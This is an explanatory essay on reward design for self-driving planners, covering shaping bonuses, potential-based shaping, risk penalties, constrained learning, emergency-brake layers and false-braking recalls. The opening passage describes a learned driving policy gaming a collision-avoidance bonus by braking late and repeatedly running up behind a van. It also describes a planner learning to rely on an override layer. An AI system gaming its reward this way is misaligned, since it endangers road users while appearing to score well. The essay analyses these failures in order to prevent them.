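The reward from the earlier tests gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.5 times the deceleration squared for each second of braking. Adding 80 points whenever hard braking removes a predicted collision can make it better to brake late. For example, suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s has a stationary queue 60 metres ahead. If it brakes at once at 1.9 m/s², it stops a metre short of the queue and loses 14 points. If it holds its speed until the queue is 15 metres away and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in almost the same place and loses 60. The bonus turns a 46-point advantage for early braking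 into a 34-point advantage for late braking.

The car can also earn the bonus repeatedly. Suppose it is following a van that travels at a steady 10 m/s. The car approaches at 15 m/s, brakes to 5 m/s at 8 m/s² just before hitting the van, then takes five seconds to regain its speed and catch up again. Each cycle lasts 6.25 seconds and covers the same distance as following normally. The car loses 40 points for braking and gains 80 from the bonus, for a net gain of about 380 points a minute. If it hit the van once every 300 cycles, or about every half hour, its gains would still exceed a collision penalty of 10,000 points, ignoring the reward it would lose after the crash.

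A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem. If 5 m/s² counts as hard braking, the car loses only 10 points by braking from 12 to 8 m/s, so repeating the cycle raises its score whenever the bonus is above 10. But with a collision penalty of 100, stopping for a pedestrian scored 36 points less than accepting a 50% chance of hitting them. A bonus large enough to correct that choice would also encourage tailgating.

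Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes the same mistake with a cyclist. In a simple version, every move costs 1 point and arriving earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns 3 points, going forwards and back gains 1 point, so a rider who keeps doing this and never arrives can collect more than one who does. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen cites, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

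Some designers restrict the bonus to justified stops. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* rewards stopping at a red light or for a pedestrian, and penalises stopping without a reason. An earlier version penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance. The car stopped too early when this distance was large, and when it was smaller, the car learned to avoid the penalty while breaking the rules. The designers then placed an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line, so that stopping became ordinary car-following.

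### Guidance that doesn't change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe way to add guidance. The designer assigns each state s a potential, Φ(s), which is a number for how promising that state is. Each step then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is −40 when the car is within two seconds of a collision and zero otherwise. Without discounting, the car loses 40 points when it enters the danger zone and gets them back when it leaves. Running up behind the van and braking then adds nothing overall, and the car still loses points for the braking.

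The same cancellation happens along any trajectory. Adding up the discounted extra rewards over T steps gives

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on where the car started and not on what it did, so it can't change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single steps around a loop may still earn extra reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

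Ng and colleagues also showed that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer cannot be sure that any other added reward for moving between states will leave the best policy unchanged.

Because the final potential is set to zero, a car that crashes in the danger zone gets its 40 points back at the moment of impact. Not returning them would amount to a larger collision penalty, which might be a good idea but would change the objective. Potential-based shaping can therefore make a contact-only penalty easier to learn from, but it can't correct a penalty so small that the original objective ranks hitting a pedestrian above stopping, because the shaped objective keeps the same ranking.

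Because every policy's total shifts by the same amount, shaping doesn't change the ranking of the other policies either. But it doesn't guarantee that the car will find a good policy by the time training ends. Bahrpeyma warns that if designers change the potential during training, reuse stored experience, and update only one of the two potentials in a step, the terms no longer cancel.

### Penalising risk before contact

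A penalty for risk changes the objective on purpose. Unlike a bonus for escaping, it can never be better than zero, which the car gets by staying out of danger. *Balancing Progress and Safety* adds such a penalty to a reward for driving through junctions without traffic lights:

risk = [((|dₓ| − cₓ) / rₓ)^Pₓ + ((|d_y| − c_y) / r_y)^P_y + 1]^(−P)

Here dₓ and d_y are the distances to another vehicle or obstacle along and across the road, cₓ and c_y are the distances at which the two would touch, and rₓ and r_y are the desired clearances. The exponents Pₓ and P_y set how much each direction matters. P is 4, so the penalty is 1 at contact and falls to about 0.06 when the gap straight ahead equals the desired clearance.

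The reward applies this formula once with fixed clearances and once with clearances that grow with speed. For a stationary obstacle, the speed-dependent clearance is the distance the car would need to stop if it accelerated for 0.3 seconds and then braked at 4 m/s². This is 9.7 metres at 6 m/s and 4.1 metres at 3 m/s. If the obstacle is 5 metres ahead, slowing from 6 to 3 m/s cuts the penalty from 0.39 to 0.02. This calculation treats a negative difference in the formula as zero, since otherwise an obstacle straight ahead would count as almost no risk. For vehicles on crossing paths, the reward uses time to collision instead.

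The car therefore benefits from braking before any crash, which helps with the slow learning caused by penalties that apply only on contact. But the two penalties have a weight of 0.5 each, so a stationary obstacle can subtract at most 1 point per step, the same amount the car earns for driving at its top speed. The collision penalty still has to be large enough to make braking better than hitting the obstacle.

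The researchers trained one car on progress and traffic rules alone, a second with lane, speed and comfort terms added, and a third with the risk penalty as well. The table compares the second and third cars on junctions they hadn't seen in training. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination |
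|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The reported 21% reduction in collisions is an average of 21 percentage points, which is a large improvement. However, road departures rose by almost 10 points on average, replacing nearly half of the avoided collisions with another kind of failure. This is probably because steering away from a vehicle reduces the risk penalty immediately, while the penalty for leaving the road applies only after the car has left it.

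The evidence has other limits. Both baselines are reduced versions of the proposed reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the proposed reward beats those designed by others. The cars drove at no more than 6 m/s, and even the best one collided in more than a third of runs in the densest traffic.

### Ranking harm above comfort

A more direct way to stop comfort from outweighing harm is to compare trajectories on harm first. A rulebook ranks driving rules by priority, and the planner evaluates each trajectory against them from the top down. If stopping removes a 30% chance of hitting a pedestrian, the stop is better however uncomfortable it is.

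Applied strictly, this order would also make the car brake hard to reduce a one-in-a-million risk, and would often keep it parked because that is the safest choice. Designers can treat small differences in risk as ties, but the tolerance becomes a new indifference point. If differences below 0.1 percentage points count as ties, the car will brake hard for any risk above 0.1% that braking would remove.

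A ranking also depends on how the designer measures harm. If the top rule counts collisions but ignores impact speed, braking before an unavoidable collision with a pedestrian scores the same as not braking. The comfort rule then decides the outcome, and the car hits the pedestrian at full speed because braking would be less comfortable.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* takes its order of priorities from rulebooks but turns it into weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. It puts progress near the top because a car whose objective ranks progress last may learn never to move. With these weights, one full point of risk outweighs 15 steps of maximum discomfort but not 17, so the weighted sum, though sensible, no longer guarantees that avoiding harm comes first.

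Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a limit on harm:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

J is the expected return of policy π, D is its expected total harm and η is the limit. Li and Okhrin solve this by looking for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

Here λ is the multiplier described earlier, which falls again once the car is within the limit. This approach lets an engineer choose an acceptable amount of harm without deciding how many metres of progress a collision is worth.

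The drawback is that the limit applies to the average across all trips. Suppose the limit is one collision in 5,000 trips, an emergency occurs once in 10,000 trips, and failing to brake in an emergency always causes a collision. A car that never takes evasive action, but has no other collisions, easily meets the limit. The multiplier then falls to zero, so the car's behaviour in an emergency depends only on the original reward. A separate limit for emergencies would fix this if training includes enough of them. Li and Okhrin's constraint likewise outperformed an ordinary penalty only when training included extra practice in high-risk moments.

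### Doubting the written reward, or learning it from people

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. He and Dragan's method does this to propose test scenes, but a planner can also use the remaining uncertainty about the reward while driving. Suppose a hard stop carries a penalty of 60 points, and the planner assigns a 95% probability to a true collision penalty of 100 and a 5% probability to one of 10,000. The average collision penalty is then 595, so the car brakes when the collision probability exceeds about 10%. If the penalty were known to be 100, the threshold would be 60%.

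Averaging in this way gives the same result as setting the penalty to 595. A more cautious planner, which prepares for the worst reward it still considers plausible, would use the penalty of 10,000 and brake above 0.6%, with many more false alarms. Doubt about the reward therefore protects against a penalty that is too small, but not against an outcome missing from all the candidate rewards, such as impact speed. The designer also still has to choose how cautious to be. He and Dragan's experiments support using this doubt to choose test scenes, which is easier than relying on it in an emergency.

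Learning the reward from people avoids having to write down every weight. In preference learning, people choose between pairs of trajectories, and an algorithm looks for a reward that explains their choices. A common model is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

where G is the return. The choices are more consistent when the difference in return is large.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses recordings of driving, which contain little information about emergencies. If a driver passes a pedestrian who has a 0.1% chance of stepping out, and a hard stop would cost 60 points, we learn only that the collision penalty is below 60,000. Penalties of 100 and 10,000 both fit. A driver who brakes hard for a 30% risk shows that the penalty is above 200. But careful drivers slow down well before the risk reaches 30%, so a thousand more hours of ordinary driving may add very few such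 examples. Li and Okhrin also note that high-risk situations are rare in recordings of real traffic.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) studies this ambiguity more generally and discusses how combining data sources can reduce it. For driving, this suggests adding comparisons of simulated emergencies to the recordings, so that people can judge a collision without anyone experiencing one. Copying everything drivers do in real emergencies would be a mistake, because surprised drivers often brake late.

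Training on accidents can also make a model more cautious in general without making it better at recognising danger. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five vision-language models to watch accident footage and choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping going. They also trained a second version of each model to first reason about what would have prevented the accident. This reasoning raised the share of correct first answers by 6 to 24 percentage points when the car should have stopped. When it should have kept going, the share fell in all five models, by up to 16 points.

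The models also changed their decisions about as often when Oh and Lee hid irrelevant objects as when they hid the cause of the accident. A reward learned from accident data needs the same check, although their study did not involve learning a reward from preferences. The reward should favour continuing to drive when nothing is wrong.

### A separate emergency brake

An emergency layer monitors the road independently and can override the planner. Its braking rule needn't include comfort or progress, so it can prevent a crash even when the planner's objective scores the crash as better than stopping. If it also brakes when it can't avoid an impact, it corrects for a collision penalty that is the same however severe the impact is.

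*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) adds an emergency braking layer to a learned planner in simulation. The number of runs with a collision fell from 77 to 28 out of 300, which is strong evidence that the layer helped. The reported impact speed in the remaining collisions fell only from 10.9 to 9.1 m/s.

The simple layer still failed in some scenes. It looked for obstacles in a narrow corridor ahead of the car, so it missed some that entered the corridor just before impact. With a wider corridor, it would have detected most of these earlier, but widening the corridor also caused false braking. In another scene, a sudden jump in the estimated distance reset the software's track of the obstacle and delayed braking until about half a second before impact.

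*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports both failures to brake and needless braking. In simulated crossings, its layer commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%) and in 799 of 71,497 cases that would not have led to a collision (1.1%).

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.1% can cause many needless emergency stops, because harmless crossings are far more common than dangerous ones. If a car met 10,000 harmless crossings for every avoidable collision, these rates would produce about 112 needless stops and prevent at most one collision. The real ratio could be better or worse, because the simulated crossings weren't a sample of ordinary traffic. The main driving system is also meant to handle most crossings that stay visible, leaving the layer for sudden intrusions.

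Adding an emergency-braking layer doesn't change the planner's objective. The car may still approach a blind bend too fast, and a layer that only brakes can't steer around a hazard. If engineers train the planner with the layer switched on and don't penalise its interventions, the planner may learn to rely on it and brake late. It is safer to penalise each intervention during training, or to train the planner without the layer and add it afterwards. The two systems also need clear rules for which one has priority. Uber's and Volvo's systems lacked such rules before the Tempe crash.

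### When evading does more harm

The case for restraint is strongest when evasive action puts someone else in danger. The table uses illustrative values of 100 units of harm for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 20 for a lorry hitting the car from behind, 5 for a lighter rear-end collision and 2 for hitting a small animal. Each row assumes the manoeuvre removes the original danger.

| Situation | Expected harm of carrying on | Expected harm of evading |
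|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian with a 5% chance of stepping out; hard braking has a 1% chance of a light rear-end collision | 5 | 0.05 |
| Same pedestrian; a lorry close behind has a 50% chance of hitting the braking car | 5 | 10 |
| Same lorry; the pedestrian has a 30% chance of stepping out | 30 | 10 |
| Small animal that the car will certainly hit; swerving has a 5% chance of hitting a cyclist | 2 | 5 |

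With the lorry close behind, braking hard for the 5% risk does twice as much expected harm as carrying on. Moderate braking may be better than either. If it halves the expected harm to the pedestrian and leaves a 5% chance that the lorry hits the car, the total expected harm is 3.5. In the last row, swerving is worse even though the car is certain to hit the animal otherwise.

A comfort penalty is a poor way to represent these differences, because it subtracts the same amount for hard braking whether the road behind is empty or not. An objective that includes expected harm to people behind and beside the car can discourage a manoeuvre when it would be dangerous, without discouraging the same manoeuvre when the road is clear. This requires good rear and side sensing and forecasts of how other drivers will react. The objective must also count rear-end collisions that are legally someone else's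 fault, which NAVSIM mostly leaves out.

### False alarms on real roads

Most field data on needless emergency braking come from driver-assistance systems in ordinary vehicles. In 2026, Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles because their emergency brakes could activate unexpectedly. According to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026), the company found 376 reports over about 18 months. In four of these, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind, and these collisions allegedly caused four injuries in total.

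That is about one crash for every 94 reports, but the true risk per false alarm is probably lower, since drivers are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt. The figures also don't give a rate per kilometre. They do show that false alarms can injure people, so an engineer shouldn't treat them as only a comfort problem.

Heavy vehicles can do more damage. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a US investigation of Freightliner and Western Star lorries that began in 2023. There were hundreds of reports of false braking activations, including 24 crashes, 13 alleged injuries and one death.

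*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) describes a more encouraging case, though it involved cruise control and other driver assistance instead of emergency braking. Tesla drivers complained of sudden slowdowns with no vehicle ahead. After software updates in 2022, reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the US regulator closed its investigation, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). The regulator judged the safety risk low. Better software can apparently reduce false alarms a great deal, but complaints also depend on publicity, and we can't tell from these counts whether the updates made the cars miss more real hazards.

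The benefits of emergency braking are much larger than these recalls might suggest. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that the systems reduced front-to-rear crashes by up to 52% in newer models. The study used data on 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. Switching emergency braking off to avoid false alarms would therefore probably cause far more crashes than it prevented, at least in cars with human drivers.

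Regulators require tests for both kinds of error. In the US, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) requires cars to avoid collisions in track tests at up to 100 km/h and includes two tests for false activation. Two tests can catch an obvious fault, but they are too few to measure how often a rare one occurs. Land Line reports that the regulator has since delayed the rule's 2029 deadline by two years, saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

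An engineer also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses an example from ISO 21448, an international safety standard, in which needless emergency braking may occur no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This is a strict limit, because most needless braking doesn't lead to a crash.

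Showing that a system meets such a limit takes a lot of driving. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares collision monitors at 0.5 to 2 false alarms a minute, which would be intolerable if each one triggered an emergency stop. Its test data contain only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour.

Real driving provides more data, but it is often hard to tell which activations were false, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) also points out that labelling every event by hand becomes too much work as the data grows.

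Shadow mode avoids part of this problem by recording when the software would have braked without applying the brakes. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes a system that ran this way for its first 10 million kilometres, while experts reviewed every activation and independently checked each result. If the human driver didn't take evasive action, engineers can then see whether the predicted collision happened. They can't see how the driver behind would have responded to the braking, so they still have to estimate the risk of a rear-end collision separately.
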